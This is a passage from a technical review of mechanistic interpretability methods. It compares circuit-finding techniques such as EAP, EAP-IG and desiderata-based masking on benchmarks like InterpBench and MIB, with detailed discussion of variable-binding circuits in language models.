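Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, an existing method for explaining graph neural networks. For each transformer separately, it uses features of the weights to learn a mask over the edges that is meant to preserve the original output. Its median was 0.950 without being given any known circuits, so learning from known circuits gave no clear advantage here. Tan and colleagues also reran the methods Gupta and colleagues had tested, using the same models. They describe both of their own methods as competitive with these but don't claim that either is the best available. A network trained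 on the known circuits in these models may learn patterns specific to how the models were built, and Tan and colleagues have not yet tested theirs on ordinary language models.

### One task, six algorithms

Built models also let researchers change the algorithm while keeping the task the same, which they can't do with a behaviour that a language model has learned by itself. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. They used InterpBench's training method to make 100 networks for each program, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

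These networks were used to test a measure of whether two models work in the same way. For each model, the measure creates variants by altering components outside the circuit. It checks whether the model's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score near 1 means that the two models can't be told apart by this comparison, and a score near 0 means that they can.

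Networks built from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 across the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The measure could therefore distinguish algorithms that give identical answers, and it also reflected some similarity among the sorting programs. It doesn't identify which components carry out the algorithm, and it can be used only when a circuit is already available, because the circuit is needed to determine which components can be safely altered.

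## Variable binding as a test case

The circuits in an ordinary language model aren't known in advance, but researchers can test a claim about some of its components by predicting how patching them should change the output. Much of this work concerns variable binding, which means associating a variable or an entity with its value so that the model can retrieve the value later. A model relies on binding to compute x + y from stated values of x and y, or to name the contents of one box after reading what several boxes contain.

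### Fetching a value and writing the answer

Suppose a prompt states that x = 52 and y = 30 and asks for x + y. Some components must move the value of x to the final position, and others must add it to y and write 82. To find only the components that move x, an experimenter might patch in activations from the same prompt with x = 42. Patching those components should change the answer to 72, but so should patching the components that write the answer.

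A prompt that keeps both values but asks for x − y tells the two apart. The value of x is still 52, so a component that only fetches x has the same output as before, and patching it leaves the answer at 82. A component that writes the answer now supplies 22. If every component did exactly one job, the results would be:

| Job of the patched components | Patched from x = 42 | Patched from x − y |
|---|---|---|
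| Fetch the value of x | 72 | 82 |
| Write the answer | 72 | 22 |
| Read the operation | 82 | 22 |
| Fetch the value of y | 82 | 82 |

Only the components that fetch x give 72 in one test and 82 in the other.

### Masks learned from desiderata

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, turned this kind of reasoning into a search method. They write down their predictions as desiderata and then train a mask to find components that fulfil them. Each desideratum is a set of triples:

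- an original prompt, on which the model runs;
- an alternate prompt, which supplies the patched activations;
- a target, which is the output the model should give when the right components receive those activations.

The target can be the alternate prompt's answer, the original prompt's answer, or something else. Davies and colleagues used two desiderata for arithmetic. In *value dependence*, the alternate prompt gives x a different value, and the target is the alternate prompt's answer. In *operation invariance*, the alternate prompt swaps addition and subtraction, and the target is the original prompt's answer.

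They searched LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta with 40 layers. Each layer has 40 heads and one MLP, which makes 1,640 components. As in other mask-based methods, every component has a weight w between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

w × current output + (1 − w) × output on the alternate prompt.

The other methods patch everything outside the circuit and are meant to preserve the model's output. This mask patches the components being sought, and some of the patches are meant to change the answer.

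Training minimises

value-dependence loss + operation-invariance loss + λ × penalty on patching.

Both losses use the logit difference between the answers to the two prompts. Training pushes it towards the alternate answer for value dependence and towards the original answer for operation invariance. The ℓ0.5 penalty sums the square roots of the values it applies to, which must be 1 − w, since a weight of 1 means no patching. Patching one component completely then adds 1 to the penalty, while patching two components halfway adds 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a few complete patches over many partial ones, which is probably why rounding the weights to 0 or 1 after training made little difference.

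Training all the weights together can also find heads that have no visible effect when patched alone. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) uses a learned mask because a model may contain parallel versions of a mechanism that counteract a patch to any one of them.

Davies and colleagues used 90 training and 90 test examples, with two-digit values for the variables. They counted an answer as correct if its first digit was right, and made the digits 1 to 9 equally common so that a mask couldn't succeed by favouring one digit. They patched only at the final token, where they expected the value of x to arrive.

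### Nine heads and one MLP

The percentages below show how often the model gave the target answer on test problems. The mask never saw multiplication in training.

| Patched components | Value dependence (+, −) | Operation invariance (+, −) | Value dependence (×) | Operation invariance (+, ×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Ten found with value dependence only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
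| Ten found with both desiderata | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

Without patching, the model answers the original problem, so 91% and 93% are the realistic upper limits for operation invariance. The value dependence figures of 18% and 11% are close to the one in nine that would match by chance, since two answers can begin with the same digit.

Training on value dependence alone selected ten MLP layers, nine of them in layers 27 to 36. Patching them gave the alternate answer 93% of the time, but it also changed the answer when only the operation differed. Davies and colleagues tentatively suggest that these layers write the result, which would explain both effects.

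Training with both desiderata selected nine heads in layers 11 to 19 and the MLP in layer 27. Value dependence fell to 84%, but operation invariance rose from 11% to 82%. The multiplication results are the best evidence that these components fetch a value, because a mask that only fit the training problems would not be expected to work on a new operation.

The MLP's role is less certain. An MLP works on one position at a time, so it can't fetch anything from earlier in the prompt. The MLP in layer 27 also appeared in the mask trained on value dependence alone, among the layers that seem to write the answer. It may process the value after the heads deliver it, or it may contribute to the result and account for part of the nine-point drop in operation invariance.

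A head that fetches both x and y would also satisfy both desiderata, because y must have the same value in both prompts of a triple for the targets to be right. A third desideratum could exclude such heads by changing only y and requiring the answer to stay the same. Davies and colleagues say that further desiderata are possible but don't test any.

Each percentage is also based on at most 90 test problems, so the margin of error is around eight points. Davies and colleagues chose λ using held-out accuracy, which probably inflates the results slightly. They found that about ten components was the smallest number that did well on both tests.

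The paper was a proof of concept and did not compare the mask with other methods. It shows that adding the second desideratum changes what the search finds, but it does not show that activation patching or ACDC would have done worse with the same pairs of prompts. Comparisons with other methods came later.

### Object, label or position

A component that helps retrieve a variable's value could carry the value itself, the variable's name, or the place in the prompt where the value appears. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used desiderata to distinguish these possibilities in LLaMA-7B.

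The prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and end with "Box F contains the". The list and the final statement use different word orders so that the model can't answer by finding an identical phrase and copying the next word.

They first traced a circuit of 72 heads by path patching. With all other heads replaced by their averages, the circuit answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as the full model. Picking a box at random would give 14%. They then trained separate masks within the circuit for three desiderata. In a shortened example, the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The alternate prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C.

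| What the patched heads carry | Question in the alternate prompt | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Box B, which holds the cup | cup |
| The box label | Box Y, which isn't in the alternate list | pot |
| The position in the list | Box C, which comes third | cross |

The heads that directly affect the output carried the object. Most heads in the two groups before them carried the object's position, and Prakash and colleagues concluded that the model mainly tracks where the right box is in the list. The fourth group responded to none of the three desiderata, so the researchers labeled its heads from their attention patterns, which are weaker evidence.

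Some heads belong to several groups. In the list that Haklay and colleagues reproduce, head 11.23 appears in three. This is possible because Prakash and colleagues define the circuit by both head and token position, and one head can have different functions at different positions. Davies and colleagues' mask could detect only what happens at the final token. If LLaMA-13B works in a similar way, their nine heads carry out the last steps of a longer process.

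### Three ways to retrieve a bound entity

When the list is long, position only partly explains how models retrieve the answer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed pairs of prompts for which three kinds of retrieval predict different answers. Their original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. In the counterfactual, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about what Ann loves.

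They ran the model on the original and replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from the counterfactual. The new answer depends on what that vector carries:

| Mechanism | What the vector carries | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

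A transformer that reads from left to right sometimes needs the reflexive mechanism, even though it seems roundabout. In "Tim loves tea", information about "tea" can't travel back to "Tim", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name that carries information about tea. It has to form a pointer to "Tim" and then use the pointer to retrieve the name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from three families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. In Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism accounted for nearly all answers when the patched position was first or last, but only about 20% when it was in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the patched position, which suggests that the positional signal was only approximate there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms supplied a more exact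 signal. The model relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came at the start of its group, and more on the lexical one when the answer came at the end.

A simpler explanation for an answer of "pie" could be that the patched vector already contained the answer. Operation invariance addresses the same difficulty in arithmetic. Gur-Arieh and colleagues dealt with it by changing Ann's food in the counterfactual to "cod", which isn't in the original prompt. A vector that contained the answer should make the model say "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The model didn't answer "cod" when they patched at the last layer before retrieval. It did when they patched one layer later, so the failure at the earlier layer wasn't due to a general tendency not to name things absent from the prompt.

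They also fitted a simple model of how the three mechanisms combine. It gives each candidate a score:

score = positional term + lexical bonus + reflexive bonus.

The positional term is a bell curve around the patched position, and its width can vary along the list. Each bonus goes to the single candidate that the mechanism selects. The fitted model's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the language model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. A model that put all its probability on the patched position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all candidates equally.

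That comparison exaggerates the need for three mechanisms, because the position-only model also made no allowance for near misses. Modeling the positional signal as a bell curve, without the other two mechanisms, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where in the group the answer was. More than half of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 therefore comes from letting the positional signal be imprecise, and the rest comes from the other two mechanisms.

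If retrieval depends on an object's position in the list, a circuit found for one position may not work for another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using lists of eight objects in boxes. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B from questions about the first object, keeping the top 5% of edges. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.93 on questions about the first object but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their combined edges, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%.

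This is a little surprising, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism dominates at both ends of a list. The model may use different components to represent "first" and "last", even if it retrieves by position in both cases.

### When the contents are swapped

A harder version of the task changes the bindings partway through. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses a prompt in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the contents of Boxes R and S and asks what is in Box R. A model could update its record of every box as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original record and work out only when asked that Box R now refers to the place where the sock was first mentioned.

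Oh and Demberg favour the second account. In their patching experiments, information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the final position, in the later layers. Information about the boxes took effect mainly after the swap and passed through several positions. If the model had rewritten its record at the swap, information about the sock should have reached the final position through the updated boxes.

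In a version of Gemma 2 with 672 heads, a circuit of 38 heads gave 89% accuracy when the rest were replaced by their averages. The full model scored 100%. Random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about what guessing among three objects would give.

Oh and Demberg then separated the heads that determine where the model attends from those that carry the object by patching only the heads' attention patterns. The counterfactual listed Box S before Box R, so the answer after the swap was the object mentioned first. If a group of heads determines where the model attends, patching its counterfactual attention pattern into the original run should direct the model to the rabbit. The effect was clear for one group, where the patch raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79.

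A control used a counterfactual with different objects but the same arrangement of boxes, and the logit of the new object, an egg, rose by only 0.26. This control shows little, because an attention pattern determines where a head reads, but what it reads still comes from the original prompt. That prompt has no egg in it, so the test could hardly have come out differently. The evidence for these heads' role is the large effect on "rabbit".

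### A transformer trained only on assignments

Language models learn variable binding from text that nobody designed to teach it, so it is hard to know what shortcuts they picked up. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) instead trained a transformer from scratch on programs they generated. The transformer had 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers with eight heads each.

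Each program has 16 assignments and a 17th line that queries the value of one variable. In a shortened example, the assignments are a = 1, b = a, d = 2, e = d, c = b and f = e, and the query is for c. The model has to trace c to b, b to a, and a to 1. The chain from f to 2 is a distractor.

How Wu and colleagues sampled the programs mattered because in early versions, with fewer distractors or shorter chains, models found the answer without following the assignments, for example by choosing the number at the end of the longest chain. In the final version, each new line has a 30% chance of assigning a number and otherwise extends an existing chain. The sampler chooses that chain with probability proportional to the cube of its length, so most programs contain several long chains. The answer takes one to four steps to reach, with equal numbers of programs for each step count.

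Training had three phases:

1. Up to step 800, the model learned only that the answer is a number, and its accuracy was about 12%.
2. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because the model had learned to return the number on the first line or, in some cases, the second. This often works because long chains tend to start early in the program.
3. Late in training, accuracy rose again and eventually passed 99.9%.

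Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases. Accuracy was about as high when Wu and colleagues withheld 10% of the combinations of variables and numbers from training, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

To trace the mechanism, the researchers changed the number at the start of the chain and patched activations from the changed program. The new number took effect at the right-hand side of each assignment in turn, then at the queried variable, then at the colon after it. Head 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7, moved the number through the first step. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 moved it through the second and third, and 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 moved it to the output. Head 8.3 contributed to two steps, which suggests that the model represents values similarly at each.

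The trace is incomplete. In four-step programs, the signal disappeared after the second assignment in the chain, counting from the number. The single-head experiments also covered only programs in which the answer came after line 2, because the trained model still uses its old shortcut. When the answer is on the first line of a program with two or more steps, the number moves almost directly to the final position in an early layer. The model uses the general mechanism only where the shortcut would fail.

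The model's behaviour outside the training range fits this account. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. When it was on a later line, accuracy stayed high for programs of 2 to 25 lines. The model could also follow chains of up to 13 steps as long as the answer wasn't on either of the first two lines. The overall accuracy of above 99.9% had hidden the difference between the two mechanisms. A circuit-finding method that averaged its scores over all programs would combine them.

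Wu and colleagues also used a linear classifier to try to read the value of every variable from the activations at the end of each line. It was right about assigned variables at most 31% of the time, and they suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. This can't be quite right, because the question comes on the last line, and until then the model has no information about which variable it will have to look up. It therefore has to process chains that may turn out not to matter. The classifier more likely failed because the bindings are spread over many token positions and it read only one at a time.

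### Heads with the right attention pattern

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested whether binding heads can be found just by looking for heads that attend to the right value. The tests used three language models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token.

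The 500 prompts name two people and the cities they live in, then repeat one of the names, followed by "lives in". Xu selected the five heads in each model with the strongest attention from the final position to the right city, relative to other positions, and replaced their outputs with averages. He did the same with heads that attend to the previous token and with random heads from the same layers as the selected five. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

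| Heads removed | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| Five that attend to the right city | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Previous-token heads | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |
| Five random heads | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |

In Pythia, removing the five heads that appeared to do the task raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Removing any one of them alone raised it by 13 to 23 points. In OLMoE, the selected heads had barely more effect than random ones, and the previous-token heads had by far the largest effect.

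The Pythia heads were poor candidates even judging by their attention patterns. They gave the right city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, as many heads do when the prompt contains nothing relevant to their function. Xu suggests that removing them helped because it removed the signal they pick up from the first token. But he replaced each head's output with an average, which keeps anything that is the same on every prompt. The harmful part must have varied from prompt to prompt, so a constant first-token signal can't explain the improvement.

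Excluding heads that attend mainly to the first token gave a better set for Pythia, and removing the new five lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The same rule failed on the other models. In OLMo, all five original heads attend mainly to the first token, but three help with the task. The five that replaced them had almost no effect. Xu recommends removing heads one at a time to see which ones help, though this can miss heads that compensate for each other's removal.

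The study found one clear case of harmful heads, in one trained copy of one model. Its set-up may also differ from the usual one in ways that affect the results. Xu reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name in only 57% of Mary-and-John prompts, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. Even so, one good counterexample is enough to support the main point, and an improvement of 37 points is hard to attribute to noise when random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy.

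### Scoring a circuit-finding method on binding

General methods such as ACDC and EAP-IG look for everything the output depends on. On an arithmetic prompt, that includes the late MLPs that write the sum. A binding test that counted those MLPs as errors would penalise the methods for finding components they are designed to find. A fairer test would run every method on both prompt pairs that change the value of x and pairs that change only the operation. Components that fetch x should score highly on the first kind and close to zero on the second, so an experimenter could identify them by comparing the two sets of scores.

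The predictions are also a better standard than the ten components that Davies and colleagues found. Their penalty on patching favours the smallest set that can redirect the answer, which may leave out heads that also fetch x but aren't needed for the effect. A method that found twenty heads that fetch x would have a precision of at most 50% against a list of ten. Patching all twenty and checking both predictions would be a fairer test.

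A method could add many irrelevant components to its answer and still pass this check, because patching a component that plays no part in the task changes nothing. Comparisons would therefore have to hold the number of components fixed, as they do for faithfulness.

A mask trained on the desiderata also has an advantage over methods that never used them, so the scoring should include predictions that no method was fitted to. The multiplication problems are one example, and changing only y would be another. For lists of boxes or people, the test prompts should include questions about every position in the list. Otherwise, a method could score well with a circuit that works only for the first few positions.

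## Comparison on pretrained language models without a known circuit

For most behaviours of an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true circuit or has predictions about what its parts do. Researchers can still compare methods by how closely the circuits they find reproduce the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, makes this comparison on GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, the colour questions and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a harder set of four-option school science questions. Each model is tested only on the tasks it can do, which gives eleven pairs of model and task.

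All entrants use the same counterfactual for each prompt. They upload either their circuits or a score for every edge, and the organisers evaluate these on private test prompts.

### Scoring a method at many circuit sizes

MIB's faithfulness score places a circuit on a scale between the full model and an empty circuit, in which every edge is patched:

faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference − empty circuit's) / (full model's − empty circuit's).

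The logit difference is the logit of the right answer to the original prompt minus the logit of the right answer to the counterfactual. The empty circuit behaves like the full model run on the counterfactual. In the earlier example with Mary and John, the full model's logit difference was 3.34 and the counterfactual run's was −3.20. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.70 would have a faithfulness of 4.90/6.54, or 0.75. A circuit that gives both names equal logits would still get 3.20/6.54, or 0.49, so a faithfulness of about one half can mean that the circuit doesn't favor either name.

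A single score of this kind describes one circuit. To evaluate a method, MIB measures faithfulness for circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's edges. The full model is the tenth point and has a faithfulness of 1 by definition. Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best.

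Three simplified curves show how the scores behave:

| Faithfulness as the circuit grows | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 up to half the edges, then rising steadily to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 at every size | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 up to half the edges, then falling steadily to 1 | 1.375 | 0.375 |

On the first curve, the gap from 1 contributes 0.5 over the lower half of the range and 0.25 over the upper half, for a CMD of 0.75. Choosing edges at random gives a similarly poor CMD, between 0.68 and 0.75 on the eleven pairs.

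The third curve is for a method that omits components that make the right answer less likely, so its circuits outperform the model. This raises CPR and worsens CMD. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including any undesirable behaviour.

A method's two published scores don't always describe the same circuits. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2 Small, the input version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. A curve that averages 1.85 must be at least 0.85 away from 1 on average, so one set of circuits can't have produced both numbers. This is probably because the circuits for CPR contain the edges with the most positive scores, while those for CMD contain the edges with the largest scores of either sign.

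### How much small circuits count

MIB measures circuit size on a linear scale. Results from Tan and colleagues, who followed MIB's procedure on smaller models, confirm this, because their CPR and CMD add up to 0.999 for every method, which is the distance from 0.1% to 100% on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, the first curve in the table above would have a normalised CMD of 0.95, well above what random circuits get.

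The choice of scale matters because the tested sizes are so unevenly spaced. If straight lines connect the ten points, each measurement has the following weight in the area:

| Circuit size | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% (five sizes together) | 0.034 |
| 5% | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.200 |
| 50% | 0.400 |
| Full model | 0.250 |

The full model's faithfulness is fixed at 1, so it can't affect the ranking. Of the remaining weight, 80% falls on circuits with 20% or 50% of the edges. In GPT-2 Small, these circuits have about 6,500 and 16,000 edges. Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of the hand-traced indirect-object circuit has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the total.

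Suppose one method's circuits have zero faithfulness at every size up to 5% and perfect faithfulness from 10% upwards. Its CMD is 0.074. Another method's circuits match the model perfectly at every size except 50%, where their faithfulness is 1.2. Its CMD is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is slightly worse. Yet the second method can find a working circuit of 32 edges in GPT-2 Small, while the first can't find one of 1,600. Researchers who want a circuit small enough to study should look at the faithfulness curve, since CMD barely depends on how faithful the smallest circuits are.

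### Putting nodes and edges on one scale

Some methods select whole components, and others select individual edges or even single dimensions of a component's output. MIB converts all of these into a weighted edge count:

size = sum over edges in the circuit of (dimensions of the sender kept / dimensions of the sender in total).

If a head's output has 768 dimensions and a circuit keeps 192 of them, each of the head's outgoing edges counts as a quarter of an edge. Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the model gives the percentage of edges kept.

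This means that including an early component adds many edges to a circuit. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small can send its output to that layer's MLP, to the final output, and to 37 inputs in each of the 11 later layers (three for each of 12 heads, plus one for the MLP). These 409 edges are 1.3% of the model's total, so a circuit made of whole components can't include any first-layer head at the four smallest sizes. But those sizes count so little toward a method's overall score that this restriction alone can't change it much.

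### Rankings on the four models

Averaging the figures that Arad and colleagues list for the eleven pairs gives this comparison:

| Method | Replacement used to score edges | Average CMD | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | | 0.72 | |
| EAP | Mean | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| EAP | Counterfactual | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, activation version | Counterfactual | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| EAP-IG, input version | Counterfactual | 0.07 | 1.56 |
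| Attribution patching on components | Counterfactual | | 0.59 |
| The same with integrated gradients | Counterfactual | | 0.89 |

The input version of EAP-IG has the best average on both CPR and CMD, but its lead over plain EAP is clear only on CPR, where it scores higher on all eleven pairs. On CMD, it wins four, loses three and ties four. Much of its small average lead on CMD comes from the indirect-object task with Qwen, where it scores 0.02 and EAP scores 0.15. EAP does better on the colour questions with Llama, scoring 0.09 to EAP-IG's 0.14, although that test has only 50 questions.

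The activation version matches the input version on indirect object identification but does badly on science questions with Llama. Its CMD (lower is better) is 0.30 on the easy set and 0.37 on the harder one, compared with 0.11 and 0.22 for the input version.

Counterfactual activations did better than averages on CMD for all eleven pairs. The evaluation favors them because it also patches in counterfactual activations, while edge scores computed with averages estimate the effect of a different intervention. The results support computing edge scores with the same intervention that the evaluation uses, but they don't show that counterfactual activations are better for every purpose.

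Circuits made of whole components are usually much worse. Without integrated gradients, attribution patching on components has a CPR of 0.26 on Llama's indirect-object task and on both sets of science questions, barely more than the 0.25 of a method whose circuits do nothing until they contain half the model. The colour questions are an exception. There, the component-level method with integrated gradients reaches 1.87 on Llama and 1.71 on Gemma, compared with 1.05 and 1.64 for the input version of EAP-IG. So selecting components can be enough to find circuits that strongly favour the right answer, at least on a simple multiple-choice task.

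Exact edge patching has an advantage only on GPT-2 Small, where its CPR on indirect objects is 2.30, compared with 1.85 for the input version of EAP-IG. On Qwen, it scores lower than EAP-IG on both indirect objects (1.21 vs. 1.63) and colour questions (0.85 vs. 1.16). An approximation can outperform the exact measurement because the benchmark removes thousands of edges together, while exact patching tests them one at a time.

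Mueller and colleagues also found that uniform gradient sampling, a mask-based method, performed well. They conclude that attribution methods and learned masks are the best ways to find circuits. The evidence for masks comes only from the smaller models, because uniform gradient sampling needs a lot of memory.

### The model with a known circuit

MIB includes a fifth model in its circuit track, taken from InterpBench and trained to contain a known circuit. It allows a direct check of which edges each method ranks highly. The AUROCs were:

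| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activation version | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, input version | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |

On this one small model, the input version of EAP-IG scores lower than every version of EAP, although it led on the pretrained models, and counterfactual activations score lower than averages. This is weak evidence against results from eleven pairs. A random ranking should score 0.5 on average, and with 20 true edges its score would typically differ from that by about 0.06, so even the 0.44 is probably due to chance. The differences of a few hundredths between versions of EAP deserve little weight.

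### The 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods in the 2025 competition on the benchmark. The best methods improved on existing ones in different ways.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined circuit-finding methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores that EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG give to each edge. They also tried the minimum, the maximum and a weighted average, but the plain average worked best. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG's scores as the starting values for edge pruning, so that mask training begins with a good guess. Their hybrid ensemble averages the scores from EAP, the two versions of EAP-IG and this version of edge pruning.

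Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they used them to choose edges. An edge's score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others, so its average may depend on which prompts are in the training data. They repeatedly resampled the training data, recomputed the scores, and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the most positive scores and filled the rest by absolute value. They replaced greedy selection with integer linear programming, which searches for the best set of edges that meets given constraints.

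Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. In ordinary path patching, changing one edge affects every path that uses it. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, alters the messages along a path to remove only that path's contribution.

On the three pairs for which the hybrid ensemble has results, the CPRs were:

| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen, indirect objects | Qwen, colour questions |
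|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, input version | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Improved edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Isolated paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The hybrid ensemble has the best or joint-best CPR in all three columns. Its CMD on the colour questions is 0.04, compared with 0.08 for EAP-IG's input version, but the two methods have nearly equal CMD scores on indirect objects. The ensembles have no entries for Gemma or Llama, and nobody has shown that the gains hold on those models. Arad and colleagues caution that such gaps may reflect an entrant's hardware or the deadline, and that the competition did not compare running times.

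Improved edge selection was tested more broadly, with scores on nine pairs. It beat the input version of EAP-IG on CPR in seven of them, usually by a small margin. It failed seriously once, on Llama's colour questions, where its CMD was 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Path scoring did well on GPT-2 Small but was far behind on Qwen, where its CMD for indirect objects was 0.57.

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. They left the leaderboard open to new entries after the competition.

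### Locating a variable inside a vector

MIB's second track tests only whether a method can find where a language model stores a particular intermediate variable in its activations. Researchers first name the variable in a small causal model of how the task could be solved. For addition, the variable might be the carry from the ones column.

The test swaps only the variable, such as the carry in addition. The carry is 1 in 27 + 64 and 0 in 21 + 60. If a method has found the features that encode the carry, moving them from the run on the second sum into the run on the first should change the answer from 91 to 81, because 2 + 6 tens with no carry makes 80 and the ones digit is still 1. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, as in InterpBench, except that the causal model replaces the program.

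Most activations hold several kinds of information, so a method usually re-expresses the activation vector before choosing which parts to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by learning a rotation of the vector. Suppose a vector has two entries and the variable is stored in their sum. The original run has (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, and the counterfactual run has (5, 5), with a sum of 10. Swapping only the variable should change the sum to 10 and keep the difference at 2, which gives (6, 4). Swapping only the first or second entry gives (5, 1) or (3, 5), which also changes the difference. DAS can learn to treat the sum as a single feature and swap only that.

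Davies and colleagues used desiderata-based masking to select components for variable binding. Here it selects individual dimensions of a vector. It can also select principal components or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The following accuracies are for Llama, averaged over its layers. The last column uses prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of", where the method has to isolate the continent from other facts about the city.

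| Method | Position of the right option | Carry | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% | 54% | 75% |
| Mask on plain dimensions | 66% | 47% | 68% |
| Mask on principal components | 53% | 37% | 62% |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 58% | 38% | 64% |
| Swap the whole vector | 46% | 35% | 53% |

DAS generally did best, but for the carry in Gemma, masking plain dimensions reached 43% at its best layer and DAS reached 35%. Neither score is high enough to conclude that the method has located the variable, and the model may not compute an explicit carry.

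Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain dimensions, except for one-point leads at Gemma's best layer for a city's continent, its language and the carry. This is disappointing, because sparse autoencoders are meant to find more meaningful units than single dimensions. The result applies only to the autoencoders and variables in the benchmark, and Mueller and colleagues note that the autoencoders' results ranged from close to the best methods to close to the worst.

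One team in the 2025 competition added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. On Llama, accuracy rose from 75% to about 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. The simpler of their two versions didn't help with the carry, where it scored 53%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough nonlinear method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use. The team's simpler version did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but a control with a variable known to be absent would be better evidence.

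### Aligning components with the answer

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) try to avoid both gradients and patching during the search. They run the model on each of the two possible answer tokens by itself, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and subtract the resulting vectors to get a direction that distinguishes the answers. They then compare each component's output on the original and counterfactual prompts, and give the component a high score if its output changes along that direction. To score edges, they work backwards and divide each component's importance among the earlier components that supplied its input.

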